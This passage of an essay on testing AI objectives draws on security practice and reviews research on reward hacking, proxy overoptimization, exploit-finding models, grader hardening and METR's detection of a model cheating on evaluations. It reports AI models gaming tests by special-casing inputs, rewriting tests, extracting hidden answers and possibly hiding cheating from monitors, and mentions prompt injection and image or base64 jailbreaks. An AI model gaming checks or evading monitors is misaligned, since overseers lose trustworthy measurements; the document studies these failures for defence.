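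Stronger agents did worse on the true reward under five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the drop was sudden because the agent switched to a different strategy at a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case. Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward would not have helped much either, since the two were strongly correlated in most of the simulations.

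The other four proxies didn't cause this kind of damage. One of the Riverraid proxies rewarded an agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points in the ordinary game. But some agents found a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything. The proxies were deliberately flawed, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real objectives fail this way.

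### Curves that could be extended

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and then use as an AI objective. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as the ground truth instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements and optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to score higher on the proxy.

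They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimized model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the true score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

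Here α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the peak true score from that size.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tried values up to 60,000. This is good evidence that a tester who has seen the effect of a little optimization can sometimes predict the effect of more. But the extrapolation was shorter than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests. KL rose from about 6 to about 10, and d, the scale that the formula uses, rose only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

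They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and had less to gain, but both models' true scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. The stronger model therefore did not exploit the proxy more in this experiment, though they compared only two sizes.

The two studies' results may differ because of how the extra strength was used. Best-of-n draws more answers from the same model, much as a bigger cluster runs more inputs from the same fuzzer, and the average result changed gradually. In the traffic simulation, larger agents parked, a strategy that smaller ones had not adopted, so a curve fitted to the smaller agents' merging could not have predicted it. Gao and colleagues expected a limit of this kind. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy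 deliberately, and warned that their curves may stop holding for models that can.

Later studies have mostly extended the smooth curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

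√min(log M, K)

The fits explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the amount of data, ten times as much data justifies raising the KL limit by only about 2.3. Optimizing further than the data supports risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

There are exceptions even with reward models. In some of the best-of-n experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward stayed flat or fell at low and moderate values of n, then rose suddenly at high ones. Extrapolating from the low values would have missed the rise. In other experiments, the true reward fell from the start.

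### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to predict behaviour that never appears in the test but may appear after release.

They start from the fact that a model's answers are partly random. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the elicitation probability, p. A Good-Turing estimate needs something to have appeared at least once, but p can be measured for a prompt even if no harmful answer has ever appeared. The method works as follows:

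1. The tester takes a sample of prompts and estimates p for each, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. The tester converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, the tester plots the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b.
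4. The tester extends the line. The worst of n prompts should be near the point where the share is 1/n, so solving log(1/n) = aψ + b gives its score, which the tester converts back into a probability.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in a million (10^−6) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. On a straight line of this kind, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third. The chance would then be about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000, and 1 in 15 for the worst in a million. A tester who had sent 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

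Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, written by another model. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts of the worst prompt, using samples of 100 to 1,000, 72% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They had similar success in forecasting whether a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

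An error of a factor of ten is tolerable when the alternative is to assume the risk is zero. But the method assumes the later prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test a change in distribution, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. They also forecast the behaviour of one fixed model, and a new model would have different probabilities.

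One of their experiments used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should generate more attack prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a more capable one. Choosing by forecast was correct 63% of the time, against 54% for always picking the more frequent winner, and 79% of the time when the difference was large. However, the forecasts needed sample prompts from both models, so they did not predict the stronger attacker's success from the weaker one's record.

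Optimization changes the distribution on purpose. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a grader's error that is rare under the original model may become common once something selects for high scores. Suppose one answer in 10,000 tricks a grader into giving it a higher mark than any honest answer can get. Someone who takes a single answer will almost never meet it. But someone who generates 60,000 answers and keeps the best will get a trick answer 99.8% of the time:

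1 − 0.9999^60,000 ≈ 0.998

A tester who knows the original rate can do this calculation in advance for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning is harder to predict because each round of training changes which answers the model produces, and so which errors it can find in the next round.

### Whether stronger models cheat more

Several recent benchmarks measure how often language models exploit flaws in their objectives when they get the chance. Their results differ on whether stronger models do this more often.

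In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On the tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, more capable models generally cheated more, and the strongest model, GPT-5, cheated on 54% of one set. But newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) also reports that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less, while o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more often on ambiguous problems. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

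*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden ones. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones usually had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores because they were better at working out what the tests were for. Even the strongest models had some gap.

These results are encouraging for people who use the models but less useful for judging an objective, because they measure a model's inclination to cheat as well as its ability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) shows that the two don't always go together. In one comparison, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest on a measure of how well a model could predict what a grader would accept, yet it cheated less than the other models trained to follow instructions. Training will reinforce an exploit that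 a well-behaved model would have left alone. The same study found that visible cheating appeared only above a certain model size, once a model could predict the grader, so tests on smaller models would have given little warning.

A low cheating rate can also mean that the exploit was too hard to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the answer to a word puzzle in a computer's files at six levels of difficulty and ran each of five models 30 times per level. Cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two of the models cheated every time at the easiest level, where the answer was in plain sight, and never at any other. Testing those two only at the harder levels would have shown no cheating. A model that was better at searching but equally willing to cheat might well have cheated at those levels too, unless it took the extra concealment as a sign that the file was off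 limits.

*EvilGenie* raises a related doubt about the downward trends. Its tasks stay the same while models improve, and models cheat less on problems they can solve honestly. Cheating may therefore have shifted to harder tasks more than it has declined.

### Exploit-finders of different strength on the same graders

Exploit-finders are told to cheat, so their results depend little on whether a model is inclined to. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an exploit-finder called BenchJack and ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on most of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

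In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) made perhaps the most direct comparison between a weaker and a stronger exploit-finder. He took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a bug in an open-source project and the project's tests decide whether it succeeded. He asked Claude Sonnet 4 for up to three patches per task that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then gave the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same prompt.

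A patch that passes the tests may be a correct repair, so Rajan ran each patch alongside the developers' own repair and counted it as an exploit only if the two behaved differently on some input. Without this check, he would have counted 14 tasks as exploitable by Sonnet 4, including three where the model had submitted a correct repair.

Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22%. In three runs, Sonnet 5.5 found them in 28, 29 and 28, or about 58%.

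Sonnet 4 had found no exploits in 38 of the tasks. With the same prompt and the same limit on attempts, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 28 tasks in a single run. At most 11 of those were outside the 38, so the stronger model exploited at least 17 of the 38 graders (45%) that Sonnet 4 had not. The three runs together found exploits in 35 tasks, which raises the minimum to 24 of the 38.

Many of these exploits are arguably fairly harmless, because the patch differs from the real repair only on inputs that nobody had complained about. If we count only differences on cases that the fault report describes, the totals fall to 4 tasks for Sonnet 4 and 9 to 12 for Sonnet 5.5. By that count, at least 5 of the 45 graders that survived Sonnet 4 failed in each Sonnet 5.5 run, which is a much smaller share. The tasks also came from only two projects. Rajan concludes that such a rate depends on both the tests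 and the attacker, so auditors should always say which attacker they used.

He also audited SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks. Single-shot attacks still worked on 23 of the 100 tasks he sampled. The graders in Terminal-Bench-Science, a science benchmark, held up much better against an AI red team, which failed to exploit any of the 61 tasks. But when Rajan altered the correct outputs directly to see what the graders would accept, he found they were lenient in a way the attacks had missed.

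### When the weaker exploit-finder runs out of ideas

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tests a stronger model on a grader that a weaker exploit-finder failed to break and labeled secure. In the paper's system, a "hacker" looks for an exploit, a "fixer" changes the grader to block it, and a "solver" checks that an honest solution still passes. The hacker then tries again, and the loop stops once it fails three times in a row.

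The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer on KernelBench, which asks models to write fast programs for graphics processors. They varied whether the hacker could read the grader's source code and whether fixers working on different tasks could share their repairs. Afterwards they scored attacks by two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which had seen the source code.

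| Help in the loop | When the hacker gave up | Gemini 3.1 Pro's success | Claude Opus 4.7's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop, original grader | | 76% | 61% |
| None | Round 2 | 20% | 61% |
| Shared repairs | Round 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Source code | Round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Had not given up when the run ended | 0% | 0% |

Without help, the weaker hacker ran out of attacks after two rounds. Yet Opus 4.7 succeeded exactly as often against the repaired grader as against the original. The repairs stopped most of the attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belongs to the same family as the hacker. Zhong and colleagues expect models of the same generation, with similar training data and abilities, to think of similar attacks, and the Gemini result is consistent with related models doing so. If they are right, an exploit-finder's failure to find more exploits is better evidence of how the grader will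 hold up against an optimizer that closely resembles the exploit-finder.

Access to source code made the same weak model much more thorough. On one task, 49 attempts without the source all missed an exploit that attackers with the source found twice. The exploit slowed down the reference program that the grader used for comparison, which made the submission appear 93,862 times faster.

The zeros in the table are less certain than they look. They come from 49 attempts per model on a single task, though every task in this part of KernelBench uses the same grader. Zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also collected the stronger models' attacks once and replayed them against each version of the grader, so the models couldn't adapt their attacks. This makes the zeros less reliable but doesn't undermine the 61%, since those attacks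 worked without being adapted.

### Isolated graders and better-informed attackers

Some of the same researchers addressed that weakness in a follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They first moved the grader into a separate sandbox and let only a listed set of output files pass between the two environments, so an agent could no longer tamper with the grader directly. Then they ran the loop for up to 15 rounds with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model from OpenAI, which could read the grader's source code. Finally, stronger models attacked the repaired graders.

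The table gives the share of successful attempts by Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents on command-line work.

| State of the grader | No extra information | Given published exploits | Given the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
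| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

A weaker model can make a grader harder for a stronger one to exploit. In this test, doing so lowered Opus 5's honest success rate only from 93.1% to 91.2%. Giving the weaker model, Luna, an advantage by letting it read the source code also helped. When Luna could not read the code, Opus 5 exploited the grader without extra information in 25.8% of attempts, about twice as often as when Luna could.

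But the size of the improvement depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Published exploits soon became a poor guide because they targeted a grader that no longer existed. Between rounds 5 and 15, the success rate for attackers with the source code fell by another ten percentage points but was still 63%. The rate without extra information barely changed over the same rounds, which on its own might suggest that little remained to be found.

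The contrast is sharper on KernelBench, where another weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made the repairs. Opus 5 failed every attempt on all 53 tasks without extra information, but succeeded in 81% of attempts when given the source code. So even when a strong attacker finds no exploits, the same attacker may find them with better information.

It is unclear which column better represents training. Models in training don't usually see the grader's source code, but they get far more than three attempts per task and a score each time, so they may gradually learn what the grader checks. Zeng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning against the repaired graders to future work, so for now the figures for a single strong attacker are only a substitute for that experiment. The study also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to judge which successes were exploits, so it would have missed any exploit that Sol mistook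 for honest work.

The two papers also differ in how many tasks they count as exploitable. Both report an audit of command-line benchmarks that produced 3,632 successful exploit runs. Zhong and colleagues count 323 exploitable tasks, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. Zeng and colleagues count 409, including 47 of the same 89. Each group says it removed duplicates across overlapping benchmarks, and differences in how they did so may explain the gap.

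### Exploits found during and after training

Some exploits are found only after developers have relied on the objective. Rajan examined data that had already been used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept a recorded attempt only if the patch passed the task's tests. Of the 873 attempts he could check, 169 (19%) behaved differently from the correct repair on a case that the fault report described. An AI reviewer judged 60 of these (7% of the 873) to be wrong, and the count rises to 92 if it includes every patch that either of two reviewers rejected. No human checked the labels. One of the patches contained a special rule for the path that the test used, and another checked for the test's random numbers and looked up stored answers.

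Newer tests also accept faulty work. *TestJack* (2026) reports an audit of 4,487 attempts by leading models that had passed the tests in five recent coding benchmarks, including three designed specifically to avoid weak tests. New tests written for each attempt showed that 1,545 attempts (34%) broke a requirement of the task, which reduced the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Many of these attempts may be honest but incomplete work, though a training process would still have rewarded them.

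Wrong rewards can also affect behaviour outside the task. Zeng and colleagues, citing an August 2026 Anthropic post, write that exploitable environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in language models.

The clearest case of a stronger model upsetting an established measure comes from METR, an evaluation organisation that estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

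| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour was the same in every row. By METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but it would have been far ahead of every model METR had measured if its passes had been taken at face value. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The lowest could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, or too high, because METR can only fail the attempts where it detects cheating. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

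METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the report, but METR says neither changed its conclusions. Other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, led METR to believe the model was not far beyond its rivals.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that the oracle had stopped working while the objective was still as easy to exploit.

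## Which security lessons apply to AI objectives

Lessons from software security are usually based on facts about programs or the people who attack them. A lesson applies to AI objectives only if the reason behind it still holds there.

### Clean results and stronger searchers

Böhme's estimates apply to a later attacker only if that attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. The same condition should hold for AI objectives. The experiments support this, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited many of the graders that Claude Sonnet 4 had failed to exploit.

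The condition is harder to meet in AI. An attacker may or may not have a better fuzzer than the tester, but training is meant to produce a more capable model than the one it started with. An exploit-finder built from the starting model therefore resembles the optimizer less and less as training continues.

The model being tested can also change. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that larger language models can often read instructions in base64, an encoding that turns data into ordinary characters, while smaller models may not understand it at all. A small model can therefore resist attacks hidden in base64 without being well defended. If a developer uses a small model as a grader and later replaces it with a larger one, earlier tests that found no exploits may no longer apply.

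### Pooling unlike exploit-finders

Combining password crackers worked because each tool missed different passwords. Exploit-finders also miss different exploits. On KernelBench, repairs that stopped most attacks by a model from the exploit-finder's own family did not reduce the success of Claude Opus 4.7. A pool of exploit-finders should therefore include models from several developers, and preferably some people.

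A pool of exploit-finders also gives a rough estimate of how many exploits remain unfound. Suppose one finds 20 exploits in a grader and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second has found half of the first one's exploits, so if they search independently, it has probably found about half of all exploits. That puts the total at about 30, and the two have found 25, so about five remain. But models trained on similar data probably find similar exploits, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is most useful as a warning when two finders' results hardly overlap, since many exploits then probably remain.

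### Saying which attacker failed

The Common Criteria's attack potential rates how much an attacker would need to succeed. A useful report on an AI objective would give similar information: the exploit-finder and its version, the number of attempts, what it could read and change, whether it saw its scores, and who judged the results. For example, the repaired KernelBench graders resisted Claude Opus 5 only until it could read their source code, so a report that said just "Resisted Claude Opus 5" would be misleading.

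*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) calls for similar reports from people who attack AI products. These reports would also state how often the attack worked and under what conditions, because an attack may fail nine times and work on the tenth.

The Common Criteria's scale wouldn't transfer well because it rates human expertise and working time, while a developer can run a thousand copies of a model for an afternoon. The number of attempts and the amount of computation would be better measures. The reports would also need an expiry date, since a stronger model may appear within months.

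### Oracles that have to judge intent

Fuzzing has succeeded in large part because many software failures are easy to detect automatically. AddressSanitizer, for example, can detect a write outside a program's memory without any information about the program's purpose. Whether a behavior exploits an AI objective, by contrast, depends on what the designers intended, which the grader has failed to capture.

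Some objective exploits are still easy to detect. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies models that rewrite the tests that check their work, which observers can clearly distinguish from honest attempts. Other cases are less clear. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems whose prompts showed some of the tests. One submission returned stored answers for three inputs and zero for everything else, which is plainly cheating. Another returned 0 when the input was 1 and otherwise returned the input unchanged. Deng and colleagues treat this as a harmful shortcut too, but it could be a poor attempt at an honest solution.

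Developers often use a language model as the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who test AI products at Microsoft, report that this works for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. They add that ordinary security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to grade by severity. But when a model produces something that seems harmful, testers may not know why it happened or how likely it is to recur, and they may disagree about whether it was harmful.

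An exploit-finder can also exploit the judge that scores it. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes automated attackers that earned rewards in some runs without any confirmed violation of the target's policy. False alarms waste reviewers' time. Rewarding them also weakens the attacker's incentive to find real flaws, so its failure to find any would be weak evidence that none exist.

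### What could replace code coverage

Code coverage is an imperfect guide to a fuzzer's progress, but it shows when large parts of a program remain untested. For many AI objectives, coverage is uninformative. One honest submission to the leap-year grader runs all four tests and probably every line of the grader, so coverage is likely complete before anyone has tried to cheat. If the grader is a neural network, it performs much the same calculations on every answer, good or bad.

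Testers could count kinds of exploit instead, and apply the Good-Turing formula to those that have appeared only once. But somebody has to decide when two exploits are the same kind, and a test that finds no exploits leaves nothing to count. Jones and colleagues used elicitation probabilities, which don't require counts, but the tester has to specify in advance what kind of behaviour to look for, so the method can't be used to estimate how many unknown kinds of exploit remain.

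### Imitating an adversary that does not exist yet

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to keep profiles of real attackers and update them with new intelligence, much as testers do in threat-led tests of banks. This makes sense for human attackers, who tend to prefer simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool an AI phishing detector. The attackers used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

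Testers have no threat intelligence on an optimizer that nobody has trained yet. Jones and colleagues suggest testing on past users' queries or running a small trial release. Either would help predict what future users will ask, but neither shows what a new model will try during training.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned AI system doesn't fit the usual model of a threat, because the software itself becomes the adversary, but they see a parallel with insider threats. The comparison is useful because a tester who imitates a malicious employee starts from the employee's access and doesn't need to know the employee's plans. Similarly, developers can list every file, tool and network connection that the optimizer will have, then test what someone could do with each. This might remove some exploits, but it wouldn't predict which one the optimizer will find.

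### A flaw that appears once in 10 million episodes

Training can also turn a flaw that almost never shows up in testing into a serious problem. Suppose a model finds a certain exploit by chance once in every 10 million episodes, where an episode is one attempt at one task.

| Episodes | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the test) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
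| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion (the training run) | 100 | Almost certain |

The test will almost certainly find nothing, but the exploit will almost certainly occur during training. If it earns a high score each time, training will make it more common.

The example depends on several assumptions:

1. The model initially tries the exploit as often in training as in the test.
2. Episodes are independent of each other.
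3. The exploit scores better than what the model would otherwise have done.
4. No filter removes the episode before training uses it.
5. What the model learns from other episodes doesn't cancel the effect.

A billion episodes is far more than Deng and colleagues used. Their 325 training runs had more than 19.3 million attempts in total, or about 59,000 per run. A single run of that size would have only a 0.6% chance of encountering the exploit.

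The third assumption often fails on easy tasks. In a common training method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each score with the group's average. Deng and colleagues use this formula for the strength of the push:

a = (q − μ) / σ

Here q is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, each scoring 1 or 0. If only the exploit succeeds, its push is about 3.9. The push falls to 1 if seven honest attempts also succeed, and to 0 if all the others do. Exploits therefore get the strongest push on tasks that the model can't yet solve. This may help explain why, in Deng and colleagues' experiments, cheating took over sooner when models got the easy problems first than it did with many other orders. When the hard problems arrived, honest successes were probably too rare to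 compete with the exploit.

If training does reinforce the exploit, the table's figure of 100 encounters is too low. If each encounter made the next one 1% more likely, the run would meet the exploit about 460 times, and by the end the model would be trying it about 100 times as often as at the start. If each encounter doubled the rate, the exploit would be common after about 20 million episodes. These growth rates are invented, but they show how quickly a small effect can compound.

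The fifth assumption is the least certain. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested it on a very small model that learned to multiply single digits. For each of the 64 problems, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When one wrong answer worked on every problem, the share rose to 16% on average, though individual runs ended between 2% and 56%. With a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, the share rose sharply in all ten runs.

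This happens because one set of parameters handles all the problems. Every time the model tries the wrong answer on a problem where it is marked wrong, training makes that answer less likely everywhere, including on the problem where it is marked correct. The figure of one in 10 million can therefore describe two different flaws. If an exploit would work on most tasks but the model rarely tries it, training will tend to amplify it. If the model tries it often but it works on very few tasks, training may suppress it. The choice of patch matters for the same reason. Two patches that removed the same number of grading errors produced trained models whose true accuracy differed by as much as 38 percentage points, and Li and colleagues advise developers to start by fixing the mistakes that a model repeats across many tasks.

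They also describe a theory in which training creates no new preference for cheating. If training penalizes moving too far from the original model, then ideally accepted answers become more common but keep the same proportions relative to one another. Suppose a model solves a task honestly one time in ten and exploits it one time in 10 million. After ideal training, it would solve the task honestly almost every time and exploit it about once in a million. Their experiment shows that real training departs from this ideal.

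Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned the available exploit during reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment that added examples of cheating to the models' earlier training, cheating began sooner when the proportion of such examples was higher. Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per task can also make cheating start sooner, as the example would predict, but that the initial rate of cheating alone did not determine when it took over. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that a grader's scores can rise while the share of correct answers falls, and that this can happen at one stage of training but not at another.

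The example shows that a long training run can easily encounter a flaw that the test missed, though training may not always reinforce it. The calculation assumes that the tester only samples the model's ordinary behaviour. An exploit-finder that deliberately tries to cheat may find the same flaw in a few hundred attempts.

### What AI developers can see and control

In some ways AI developers have an easier job than software companies. A browser maker rarely sees an attacker's failed attempts and may never learn about the successful ones. An AI developer runs the optimizer on its own machines and can record every attempt and score. It can also stop the run, go back to an earlier version of the model and fix the grader.

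Developers can also use simulations to predict when cheating will become common during training. Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten recorded training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They used it to predict the first step at which at least half of the attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters would involve cheating. The simulator's prediction of the typical step was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. The estimate from real runs can be less accurate because repeated runs vary so much. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real runs with these orders, cheating reached the same threshold 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

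The simulator covers only exploits that someone has already found and written a detector for, so it cannot reveal unknown ones. But it lets developers observe a weaker version of the adversary before they train the stronger one, which banks can't do with a criminal gang.

Monitoring a run can mislead developers. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, models first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to solving problems honestly, and later cheated successfully. A developer who looked only at the first two phases would have thought the problem was going away. Deng and colleagues warn that penalising whatever a monitor catches may also teach the model to hide its cheating. They cite an August 2026 post by Anthropic as evidence that loopholes had begun to outpace attempts to filter or fix them.

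Outside researchers have much less control. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), most of the recent cases were discovered only after the fact, typically in leading models that are too large, expensive and closely guarded for researchers to retrain.

### Whether AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming

Researchers disagree about how far AI testers should follow the security profession. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. Most AI products wrap a model in layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest. Security testers have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, so extending their rules and tools should be quicker and cheaper than creating new ones.

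Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties. On this view, cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. They reply that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so testers have to examine the whole system.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI testers use red-teaming too narrowly. The practice began in military war games, and they see it as a way to question the assumptions behind a plan, but AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in a model they have already built. Majumdar and colleagues want the questions to start before anyone builds anything, beginning with whether the problem needs AI at all, and to involve lawyers, managers and ethicists as well as engineers.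 They agree with Sinha and colleagues that AI testers should learn from cybersecurity, but concede that its practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues keep the penetration test but change what counts as success. Under their definition, an attacker penetrates an AI system by getting it to violate an operational objective, meaning something its owners need it to achieve. The attack must also be feasible for a stated kind of adversary, so an ordinary mistake by the model doesn't count. In their example, an attacker plants instructions in a document that is later read by an assistant that summarises security alerts, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident so that no human looks at it. A traditional test might record no breach, because the attacker stole no password and broke into no server.

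This definition fits objective exploits quite well if the optimizer takes the adversary's place. The operational objective is what the developers want, and the AI objective is how they measure it. An objective exploit satisfies the AI objective while violating the operational one. But testers can apply the definition only if somebody has written down what the developers want.

For that reason, the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues is particularly relevant to AI objectives. In the traffic simulation where agents parked cars on the slip road, the program calculated average speed correctly, but the designers had chosen the wrong measure. Security testers usually look for places where a program departs from its design, but here the design was flawed. An exploit-finder might have discovered the parked cars, though asking early whether average speed was a good stand-in for short journeys could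 have taken less work.

### What Microsoft's testers report

Bullwinkel and colleagues base their eight lessons on more than 80 operations, which covered over 100 AI products by October 2024. They are practitioners describing work on their own company's products. They ran no controlled comparison and don't report how often attackers later exploited flaws the team had missed.

Several lessons from testing AI systems would be familiar to any penetration tester. Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. One model usually refused direct requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. Ordinary software flaws also created risks. One AI video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, and a malicious file could have given an attacker access to the company's internal systems.

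The experience of Microsoft's AI red team also supports combining human work with automation. The team's tool, PyRIT, generates attack prompts, runs them at scale and scores the answers, which helps the team estimate how often a model fails. The team still relies on people to decide which risks matter, combine weaknesses in different parts of a product and recognise new kinds of harm.

Human attackers' preference for simple attacks applies less well to AI training. A person has limited time and can move on to an easier target, while a training run keeps optimizing against the same objective for as long as the developer pays for it. Training may therefore eventually reach exploits that no person would have bothered to look for.

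### Living with the flaws that remain

Bullwinkel and colleagues think that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and they borrow a modest goal from cybersecurity, which is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Security teams have four main ways to live with the flaws they haven't found:

- Layers: an attacker who gets past one defence meets another. Microsoft's video service updated FFmpeg and also cut it off from the internal network, which limits the damage from the next flaw.
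- Monitoring: staff watch for signs of an attack, so that they can respond before it spreads.
- Bounties: companies pay outsiders to report flaws, which adds searchers with different methods.
- Quick patches: developers repair a flaw soon after somebody reports it.

These methods help even when no complete repair exists. Sinha and colleagues give the example of Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that nobody can fully patch. The industry blocks the attacks it knows about and makes others harder to carry out.

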